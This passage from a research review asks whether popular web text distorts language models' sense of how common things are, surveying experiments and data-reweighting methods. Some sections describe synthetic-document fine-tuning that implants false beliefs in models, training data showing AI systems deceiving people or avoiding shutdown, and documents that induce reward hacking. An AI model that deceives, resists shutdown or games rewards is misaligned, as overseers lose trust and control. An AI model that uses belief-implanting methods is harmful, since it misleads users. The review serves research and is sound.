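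The effect depended on the reasoning. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with the rule was just 0.28, and its predictions were noisy. A model that works through the arithmetic may output the result as its prediction, so the error could come from how the model does the task rather than from a general belief about people. Liu and colleagues suggest the training data as another possible cause, because editing removes the mistakes and fallacies of ordinary thought from books, articles and blog posts. That would also be a bias in web text, but it would make people look wiser than they are.

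People share this assumption. In a second experiment, models judged how strongly each of 47 decisions suggested that the person making it wanted a particular sweet. People interpret such decisions as if the other person were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. So models seem to have learned people's expectations of others' behavior more accurately than the behavior itself. A model could pick up such expectations from text in which people explain one another's actions, whether or not the text was popular.

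These models date from 2024, and abstract gambles are far removed from everyday life. Some newer evidence covers the choices models make for themselves, which may differ from their predictions about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while the most advanced ones often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs.

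### The usual and the ideal

Models might misjudge what is normal even if the frequencies in the corpus are accurate. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that a model's examples of something reflect a mixture of what is usual and what is ideal. Psychologists had already found this in people, whose idea of a normal amount of television lies between the average amount and the amount they think best.

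The researchers calculate the pull of the ideal from the model's average, its ideal and its sample, the first number it gives:

pull = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

The pull toward the ideal is 0 if the sample equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so the pull was 0.07.

In the experiment with the invented hobby of "glubbing", the weekly hours in the prompt averaged 45. GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 when the prompt described more glubbing as healthy, and 36.5 when it described less as healthy. When the researchers assigned the grades for good and bad amounts at random, the shift disappeared. The model could not have learned how common glubbing is from its training text, so skewed frequencies in that text can't explain the shift.

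The pull toward the ideal also affects what models treat as typical. GPT-4 rated short descriptions of teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things on how average, how ideal and how typical each was. In 39 of 46 cases, its typicality rating fell on the ideal side of its averageness rating. The test slightly favored the theory, because one of the three typicality questions asked whether the description was a "good example".

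The project's summary of its much larger 2025 version, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, reports that samples drift towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models, and that the drift is stronger in larger models and after post-training. In one case, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to give patients shorter recovery times than its own estimate of the average. The researchers have only roughly separated the effects of pretraining and post-training. Jang and colleagues also trace lopsided samples to post-training, but there is no particular reason why repeating the most likely answer would shift a model's samples towards the ideal.

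For misconduct, this account usually predicts the opposite of virality bias. The ideal number of lies is zero, so a pull towards the ideal would make invented people too honest, while viral text would make them too dishonest. NormReact is an exception, because the models' ideal reaction was a punishment. If a model treats confronting a wrongdoer as the right thing to do, that pull could raise how much confrontation it predicts, even if it learned from a balanced corpus. The pull would not explain the extra gossip, which the models dropped when asked what onlookers should do.

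The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose 10% of students cheat, but a skewed corpus leads a model to estimate the average at 20%. If the ideal is zero and the pull toward it is 0.5, 10% of the students in the model's stories will cheat, the same as the true rate. A researcher who checked only the stories would find no bias, even though the model's estimate of the average is twice the true rate.

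## Does training on popular text change what a model believes?

Comparing a trained model's answers with the facts can reveal an error but not its cause. To find out whether popular text caused the error, researchers have to change the model's training text and keep the rest of its training the same. In one experiment, researchers trained models on popular posts and measured their abilities and apparent personality. In others, they added documents that make a claim or describe a kind of behaviour, and tested whether the models' answers changed. In these experiments, researchers did not vary how often true reports of an event appeared in the training text and then ask the models how common the event was.

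### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial but engaging posts harm language models. They drew two sets of about 1.22 million tokens each from a million public posts on X. The popular set contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, and the ignored set contained posts of over 100 tokens with none of these.

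The researchers took four existing assistants, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on one set, the other or a mixture. They then gave each model a round of instruction tuning on 5,000 example requests with answers, because the extra training had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. This table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four:

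| Popular posts in the added text | School science questions, with reasoning | Finding common words in a long text | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 77.2 | 91.8 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 75.7 |

The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a standard multiple-choice test. As the share of popular posts rose from 0 to 100%, Llama's accuracy fell by about 15 points, and that of the other three models fell by 4 to 7 points. Most of Llama's wrong answers included no reasoning, although the prompt asked for it.

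The psychopathy score comes from a questionnaire in which the model chooses responses to everyday situations. It is poor evidence that popular text gives models a darker character, because training on ignored posts alone also raised it, from 2.2 to 39.7, and an even mixture of popular and ignored posts raised it less than that. The other three models scored only 1.1, 2.1 and 12.2 after training on popular posts. For one of them, Qwen3 4B, this was a large fall from its original 21.5.

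### Popularity or length?

The main test can't separate popularity from length, because the popular posts were also short. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated it on Llama 3 8B with posts chosen by popularity alone or length alone. On the science questions, the model scored 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than on ignored ones, and 10.0 points lower after training on short posts than on long ones. Length mattered slightly more than popularity on a set of long-text tasks (16.9 points against 13.7) and much more for the tendency to comply with harmful requests (28.6 against 6.4).

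The training text doesn't include how many likes a post received, so popularity can affect a model only through the words. Popular posts may differ in subject, tone or author, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The short, popular posts were more negative than the long, ignored ones, with an automatic classifier giving them an average negativity of 0.175, compared with 0.058. Duplicate posts can't explain the damage, since the popular set contained fewer of them than the ignored set.

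Two further comparisons show how much depends on the choice of control. Xing and colleagues trained the same model on randomly chosen posts, and on ordinary web pages from C4, the cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl:

| Added text | Science questions | Long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

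Fewer than 3% of posts in the collection had more than 500 interactions, so the random sample contained few popular ones. Training on it still caused most of the drop in long-text scores, probably because about half of all posts are short. On the science questions, models trained on random posts did no worse than those trained on web pages, and models trained on short, popular posts scored more than 9 points below both. The science result is better evidence that choosing popular posts matters, though the effect is smaller than the 15 points in the main test.

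### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to undo the damage to Llama 3 8B. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes than before. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. Some of that improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

Further training only partly repaired the models. Increasing the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples worked better than training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text. The best repaired models still scored below the original, by 17.3 points on the science questions and 9 on the long-text tasks. These are small amounts of data by the standards of model training, so training on more might help more.

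The damage also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. When the researchers cut it to a tenth, the long-text gap between popular and ignored posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

### Lower scores are not false beliefs

The study didn't test models' estimates of how common, normal or dangerous things are. A model could lose 15 points on school science and still estimate the murder rate correctly, or keep its score and attribute half of all deaths to murder.

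The four main models were small. Xing and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on popular posts, and its accuracy on the science questions fell by about 5 points when it answered without reasoning. They compared it only with the original model, so some of the drop may come from further training itself rather than from the popular posts. In all these tests, the posts came near the end of training and were not mixed with other text, whereas in ordinary pretraining such posts are mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

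If the researchers have kept their models, they could test whether those trained on popular posts believe different things from those trained on ignored posts, without any new training. They could ask each model how many people die from each of the 41 causes of death in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study, or what strangers do when somebody breaks a social rule.

### Documents that assert a false fact

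Experiments on beliefs themselves have mostly used false claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic-document fine-tuning, a method that Anthropic researchers had described earlier that year. It works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
2. A language model writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long.
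3. The researchers mix these with the same number of ordinary web pages and train an existing assistant on them.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They checked whether the model used each claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with the model and examined its internal representations. Most of the claims passed most of these tests. The model usually kept to the claim even when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, were much more fragile.

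In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, models typically began to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents strengthened belief further, especially in the least plausible claims.

In a test that resembles how claims spread online, Slocum and colleagues also trained on fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often to keep the amount of training fixed. This worked about as well as using more distinct documents for plausible claims, but not for blatantly false ones. For one blatantly false claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. So repeated copies can be enough to make a model accept a plausible claim, and deduplication could weaken this effect.

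A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single account repeated the claim when asked about it directly, but was much less likely to apply it elsewhere than a model trained on varied documents. In this setting, at least, it made no difference whether the documents named real experts and institutions, invented ones, or none.

Training on a false claim can also have effects beyond that claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. After this training, the models were worse at telling whether things such as Hogwarts were real or fictional. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks could miss this kind of damage.

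The effect of training also seems to depend on how close a question is to the training topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations, the ideological shift faded on questions further from those conversations, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

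Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned a great deal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the pretraining text, to find out whether models trained on text about AI systems misbehaving go on to misbehave.

The researchers compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the text with repeated pages from the rest. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and well in the other's.

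The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and offered a good action and a bad one. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the test scenarios, and the researchers held back another 1,503 to see whether the effect carried over. This table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios (%) | Held-back scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
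| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| More AI systems behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| More AI systems behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new scenarios. With two options, a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had become less decided, not that it expected AI systems to behave badly. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could also explain small gaps.

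The number of documents can't explain the results on its own either. Suppose a model's rate of misbehavior matches the share of AI systems that misbehave in its training text, and ordinary text contains N relevant accounts, 45% of them bad. Raising the share to 51% takes about 0.12N more bad accounts. Lowering it to 9% takes 4N more good ones, over 30 times as many. Yet the two synthetic sets were almost the same size, averaging 2,780 bad and 2,815 good documents per covered scenario, so the content of the documents must have mattered too. Tice and colleagues note that the good documents often showed an AI system considering the bad action and then rejecting it.

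Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model whose pretraining included good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. The effect of a skew in pretraining text can therefore disappear or reverse in the finished assistant.

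Before post-training, synthetic documents had more effect when the researchers added them only near the end of training, even though they used about a tenth as many. If the same is true of news, the last few billion tokens a model trains on could disproportionately affect its beliefs about the world.

### Claims or mentions?

Virality bias mainly concerns true reports that appear too often, so it matters whether these experiments changed what the text asserts or only how often it mentions something. Slocum and colleagues changed what it asserts. Belief rose substantially when they revised weak documents to state the claim more directly and consistently, whereas making the documents more realistic had much less effect. This suggests that the assertions caused most of the change in belief.

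*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary work in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less frequent. So a statement about what a model usually does, a kind of descriptive norm, can change what it does.

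Statements about how a model should behave can also affect what it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the written specification for their conduct. Two models could then end up with different values after identical later training, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to testing frequency of mention, because many of its documents describe particular cases, as crime reports do. But the documents also include reasons for each choice. The researchers measured what the model chose to do and didn't ask it how often AI systems misbehave.

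Evidence about bare mentions is mostly statistical. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated how much models answer factual questions with whatever word appears most often alongside the subject. For example, a model might give a person's birthplace as the city most often mentioned with them. Trained models showed this tendency, while models with random parameters mostly didn't. However, the estimates came from existing models and texts, not from retraining on altered text. The Cross-Care comparison of disease mentions with models' rankings is only correlational. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) also reports a correlation, in which models were slightly less likely to call a hedged falsehood false if they judged that people often said such things.

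*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that models can turn frequencies into explicit knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned models on the outcomes of individual tosses of coins with invented names. They then asked the models whether a given coin was biased, or which of four coins to use to get heads. The models could identify biased coins even though no training example stated the bias.

But those outcomes were a fair sample of each coin's tosses. If people had written down every head but only half the tails, as in the earlier coin example, a model with no other information could not recover the coin's true chance of heads.

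### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trains models on two corpora differing only in how often true reports of an event appear, and then asks the models how common the event is. Studies of other questions show how to build one. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) removed sentences containing 60 chosen verbs from BERT's training text, put them back at set frequencies and retrained the model to test its grammar. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) trained small models on artificial corpora with identical counts of words, names and answers, and varied only how the evidence for each answer was spread over invented eras.

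The same approach would work for accidents in an invented country, about which no model could have prior knowledge. Suppose the country's official register lists 20,000 lift accidents and 20,000 ladder accidents a year. Every corpus contains one report on each of 1,000 ladder accidents, and only the coverage of lift accidents changes:

| Corpus | Lift accidents covered | Articles per accident | Copies of each article | Documents |
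|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| More accidents | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| More articles | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 |
| More copies | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Every report matches an entry in the register, so all are true. Unrelated text brings the corpora to the same length. If a model's estimates for lift accidents depend on the number of documents, they would be higher with any of the last three corpora, but if they depend on the number of separate events, they would be higher only with the second.

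A higher estimate for lift accidents would not always be a mistake. Someone who had read reports of 10,000 different lift accidents and 1,000 ladder accidents, and knew nothing else, could reasonably think lift accidents were more common. Each corpus therefore needs a second version with a few pages stating the register's totals. If a model has read that the totals are equal and still gives a higher figure for lifts, the extra coverage has distorted its estimate.

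The researchers would ask each model how many accidents of each type happen per year and have it write fictional accident reports. If ten times the coverage doubled the estimate, the exponent c in the earlier equation for causes of death would be about 0.3 (log 2 / log 10). A hundredfold difference in coverage, like the one between homicide and heart disease in American news, would then quadruple the estimate. A similar experiment on conduct could use true reports of passengers who argue on buses or ride quietly.

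Researchers should test the models both before and after post-training, because post-training can introduce its own errors. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports tests in which a common way of training models on people's preferences between answers led the models to assign probability to hazards that could not occur.

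A first version of this experiment would be affordable. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 synthetic documents, more than this design needs for lift accidents. Fine-tuning an existing model on the accident reports would be quick but could exaggerate the effect, because text seen late in training seems to influence a model more. Mixing the reports into pretraining would be more realistic. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so researchers might start with much smaller models and train several on each corpus to measure how much results vary by chance.

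This design tests whether extra coverage changes a model's estimates, whatever caused the coverage. To test the effect of popularity, researchers could use real articles, such as the 95,282 whose shares Watson and colleagues counted. They could train one model on widely shared articles and another on rarely shared articles of equal length from the same newspapers and months. Matching the articles by subject as well would show whether popular treatments of a subject affect estimates. Without this matching, the results would also include the effect of which subjects people choose to share.

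## Can the bias be corrected by reweighting the training data?

Survey researchers have a standard way to repair a skewed sample. If a poll reached one pensioner in 100 but only one student in 1,000, they count each student's answer ten times as heavily. Developers could treat documents the same way and give each one an importance weight:

weight = topic's share of the world / topic's share of the corpus

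A model would then train three times on a document with a weight of 3, and on only half of the documents with a weight of 0.5. Filtering is already a crude form of reweighting. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that discarding a document amounts to giving it a weight of 0.

### What the ideal weights would cost

In the invented example of two causes of death, cause A killed 900 people and filled 9 pages, while cause B killed 10 people and filled 200 pages. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can set each page's weight to deaths divided by pages for its cause. Each page about A gets a weight of 100, and each page about B gets 0.05. The weighted totals are then 900 and 10, the same as the deaths.

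The proportions are now right, but almost all the weight rests on nine pages. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pages that would give equally precise averages:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= (9 × 100 + 200 × 0.05)² / (9 × 100² + 200 × 0.05²)

= 910² / 90,000.5 ≈ 9.2

The 209 pages are therefore worth about 9. Milder weights waste less text but leave more of the bias in place:

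| Weight of a page about A relative to one about B | B's share of the weighted text (%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 209 |
| 10 | 69 | 76 |
| 100 | 18 | 13 |
| 2,000 (the ideal) | 1 | 9 |

A real corpus might contain a million times as many pages, and nine million pages would be enough for most purposes. A harder problem is that reporters, who wrote 9 articles about 900 deaths from A, probably chose celebrities, children and strange cases. A weight of 100 leaves that selection unchanged, so the model might learn that A is common but kills mostly celebrities. Reweighting also can't help with events that nobody wrote about, because there are no pages to weight.

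### Repeating some pages and discarding others

To give a page a weight of 100, developers would have to train on it 100 times. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how quickly repeated text loses value. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

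A weight of 100 is far beyond that range. It would also apply to only some of the pages, and Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the same amount of repetition on fewer samples made models worse at predicting new text. But in the experiments in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), repeating part of the data a few times or very many times did little harm, while an intermediate number of repeats did a surprising amount. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematics could largely replace fresh mathematics, but that heavy repetition of Wikipedia text was clearly worse than using more distinct Wikipedia text.

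All these studies measured how well models predict text. Repeated pages might still shift a model's estimate of how common cause A is, since Slocum and colleagues found that a few documents repeated often could implant a plausible claim roughly as well as many different documents could.

Developers could avoid repetition by keeping every page about A and one in 2,000 of the pages about B. In a corpus a million times larger than the example, this would discard 199.9 million of 209 million pages. Much of that text would be useful. In the Dolma corpus that Jia and colleagues studied, for example, developers would have to cut the number of documents for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, from 204,479 to about 9 to bring it into proportion with normal eye examinations. The model would estimate the cancer's rarity more accurately, but it would have almost no text from which to learn about the disease.

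### Which world should the corpus match?

Developers could use official registers as the target for deaths, although they would still have to choose a country and a year. Most text has no such target, because no statistic gives the share of the world that consists of algebra, recipes or poetry. Weighting events by how often they happen would also give absurd results. A person takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day, so a corpus that weighted human actions this way would be almost entirely about breathing. A more sensible scheme would correct the proportions only within groups of comparable events, such as causes of death or types of accident, and leave the size of each group unchanged.

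The weights also depend on how likely each event was to end up in the text. Researchers set the chance of selection in a designed survey, but nobody knows it for a web page because it depends on reporters, readers, crawlers and filters. Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured, and a large sample doesn't remove bias from the unmeasured ones. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. The larger one had a median of 25,000 respondents, and its weighted estimates were off by 37% on average. The other, a designed survey with about 2,700 respondents, was off by 14%.

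Even perfect weights might change a model's answers less than expected. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a pretrained model can be well calibrated on several kinds of text if it can easily distinguish them. By the same reasoning, a model that recognises the opening of a crime report will continue it with the frequencies found in crime reports, even if developers have removed nine in ten crime reports from the training data. Reweighting should matter most when the context is ambiguous, as with a short question that could appear in many kinds of text.

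### A crawler that ignores links

Researchers have built several systems that change which text a model sees, though for other reasons. The earliest point at which to intervene is the crawl, where Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, replaced link popularity with a prediction of how useful each page would be for training. Their crawler works as follows:

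1. It fetches a set of starting pages and collects the links on them.
2. It fetches each newly found page and scores it with the DCLM quality classifier.
3. It adds the pages to a queue, with the highest scores first.
4. It takes the top 10,000 pages from the queue, follows their links, and repeats the process until it has 20 million pages.

Yu and colleagues simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English pages. For comparison, they simulated crawlers that chose pages by the number of incoming links or at random. They trained a model with 411 million parameters on the 20 million pages from each crawl and averaged its scores on 23 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing:

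| How the crawler chose pages | Pages crawled (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming links | 20 | 0.156 |
| At random | 20 | 0.175 |
| Incoming links, then the best-rated half | 40 | 0.187 |
| At random, then the best-rated half | 40 | 0.196 |
| Predicted training value | 20 | 0.213 |

The link-based crawler still did worse when it collected 80 million pages. Yu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would need 96 million to match their own crawler, which needs only 21% as many. That figure rises to 48% if it includes the pages their crawler downloaded to score but never selected.

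Choosing pages by links was worse than choosing at random, so developers could apparently drop the preference for well-linked pages without losing anything on these tests. But the new crawler instead chooses pages using a classifier trained partly on popular Reddit answers. It also relies on good pages linking to other good pages, so it may never reach a page that only low-scoring pages link to. The simulation left out revisits and politeness rules, which strongly affect what Common Crawl collects.

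### Mixing well-linked and obscure sites

Developers can also use links to rebalance text that a crawler has already collected. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, ranked 13.9 million hosts in Common Crawl's link map and then trained models on different mixtures of central and peripheral hosts. They call the method WebGraphMix. It uses two measures of centrality:

- **Betweenness centrality** counts how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. If several paths are equally short, each counts as a fraction.
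- **Katz centrality** gives every host a small basic score and adds a fixed fraction of the scores of the hosts that link to it.

The measures can disagree sharply with harmonic centrality. Take the earlier network in which four sites link to a hub and the hub links to a fifth site. If the basic Katz score is 1 and the fraction is one half, the scores are:

| | Harmonic | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|---|
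| Hub | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth site | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth site is easy to reach but doesn't link to any other site, so its betweenness is zero. In the real link map, Facebook, Google and YouTube have very high betweenness. Hosts near the bottom include a small film company and a personal creative writing site.

With models of about 1.4 billion parameters, random sampling scored 39.8% on 23 tests. An even mix of central and peripheral hosts, ranked by betweenness, scored 41.4%. The DCLM classifier alone scored 42.3%, and combining it with betweenness raised this to 43.8%. Badoni and colleagues also trained models on only central or only peripheral hosts. This table gives the change from random sampling in percentage points:

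| Type of test | Central (betweenness) | Peripheral (betweenness) | Central (Katz) | Peripheral (Katz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −0.6 | +0.1 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.4 | +0.7 |
| Science and facts | −0.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Symbolic reasoning | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Language | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Peripheral text improved factual knowledge by about a point, while central text barely changed it. The researchers also conclude that central text helps reasoning more, but its advantage over peripheral text was only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

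At about 400 million parameters, the best mixture beat random sampling by 0.1 points. The researchers suggest that the method works better in larger models. But they picked the best of several mixtures at each size, and the best one for the smaller models used Katz centrality with only 25% central text. The results don't show how the gain from any one mixture changes with model size.

An even mix of the central and peripheral groups doesn't necessarily correct for popularity. If each group made up a quarter of the corpus, the mix would double the share of both and drop everything in between. The best-linked sites would then have more weight than under random sampling. Like Common Crawl's domain scores, these weights also can't single out a site's viral pages.

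### Choosing topics by their effect on test scores

Reweighting by topic is closer to the statistical ideal. The difficulty is finding good weights without training a large model for every candidate mixture. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, use many tiny models instead:

1. They draw 512 random mixtures of the available sources and train a model with 1 million parameters on each.
2. They fit a regression that predicts a chosen score from the proportions in the mixture.
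3. They use the regression to predict the score of a huge number of untried mixtures and average the 100 best.
4. They train the large model on the result.

They tested this on 17 parts of The Pile. The regression's ranking of 64 untried mixtures nearly matched the ranking found by training models a thousand times larger than those used to fit it (a rank correlation of 0.97). A large model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on standard tests, compared with 45.1 for one trained on the proportions The Pile's creators chose.

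Liu and colleagues had the regression predict the model's error on text from Common Crawl because that error tracked the results of other tests well. But a mixture chosen to minimize that error is tuned to the frequencies in web text, including any virality bias.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to topics. Its system, WebOrganizer, sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. Large language models labelled sample pages, and smaller classifiers trained on those labels sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The researchers then ran RegMix with somewhat larger trial models, targeting performance on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

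The best training mixture for MMLU contained much more science, history and health, while the best one for HellaSwag contained more about hobbies, homes and fashion, and many more tutorials. A compromise between the two mixtures raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. Adding it to the FineWeb-Edu filter raised that filter's average from 54.2% to 56.2%.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a quality filter's gain comes from its choice of topics and formats. When they copied the FineWeb-Edu filter's proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each, they got 84% of the filter's gain. The same experiment with the DCLM classifier gave only 35%, so the DCLM classifier's gain depends more on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

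WebOrganizer's categories are too broad to correct base rates. Doubling the share of health pages doesn't change the ratio of glioblastoma to normal eye examinations. The method also increases any category by at most a factor of 6.5, to avoid running out of pages. Under that limit, cause A in the invented example could rise from 4% of the text to 28%, leaving cause B at 72% instead of 1%. The WebOrganizer paper acknowledges that there are many valid ways to divide the web and that none is the "ground truth".

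Weights from small trials may not suit large runs either. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), one reason is that the amount of repetition changes. Suppose a source has 200 million tokens and gets 10% of the mixture. A trial on 1 billion tokens uses half the source once, but a run on 100 billion tokens goes through all of it 50 times. A correction for virality would most need rare text about ordinary events, where this problem would be worst.

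### Matching a chosen collection

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, use importance weights in the statistician's sense. Their method, DSIR, selects documents from a large corpus so that the result resembles a smaller target collection. It first counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in both, grouping them into 10,000 bins to save memory. Each document then gets the weight

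w = probability of its words in the target / probability of its words in the corpus

Finally, DSIR draws documents at random, with chances that depend on their weights, and never draws the same one twice.

The probabilities multiply across a document, so small differences grow quickly. If every word in a text is 5% more common in the target, a 100-word text gets a weight of about 130, and a 1,000-word text gets more than a billion trillion. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes this length bias and also tests a version that averages over the words. The new filter it proposes matches the corpus to the words in benchmarks, so its target doesn't represent the world either.

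Models trained on text that DSIR selected to resemble Wikipedia and books averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 80.3% for random selection and 79.9% for a classifier like GPT-3's. Scores depended heavily on the target. When Xie and colleagues selected text for one specialised task and tested the model on another, the worst choice for each task lowered scores by 6% on average. They describe formal text as only a rough stand-in for quality and leave other targets for general models to future work.

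To correct base rates, developers could replace Wikipedia with a random sample of death records, in which heart disease and murder appear in their true proportions. But DSIR compares vocabulary rather than events, so it would favour documents written in the language of death records. A newspaper's report of a fatal heart attack might get a lower weight than a pathologist's article about a murder. To avoid this, developers could identify the events each document reports and calculate weights from those, which would require the same kind of labelling as a proper virality audit.

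### Labelling sources instead of reweighting them

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) leaves the proportions of the training data unchanged and labels each document with its source. For the first 90% of training, its method, MeCo, puts the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model receives the address as input but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them.

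A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing every web address with a meaningless code worked equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come from information about which documents belong together, not from the reputation of particular sites.

Starting a prompt with a real web address can still steer the model afterwards. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

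Source labels could help with virality bias because the model can learn separate frequencies for each source, and developers don't have to discard any data. After "the cause of death was", a model might give murder a high probability under a newspaper's address and a low one under a statistics office's. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers could do so with little compute by using a model already trained with labels. Even if the labels worked in that test, they might not help in ordinary use, because users rarely put an address before a question, and without one the model might fall back on the frequencies of the whole corpus. For everyday conduct, there may not be a source with the right proportions.

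### Aiming at real frequencies

Researchers evaluated all the methods above on tests of ability or on how well a model predicts text, neither of which measures base rates. There seems to be no published pretraining method from 2025 or 2026 that sets its weights by how often things happen. *Data Optimization for LLMs* lists greater effectiveness and efficiency as the benefits of reweighting whole domains.

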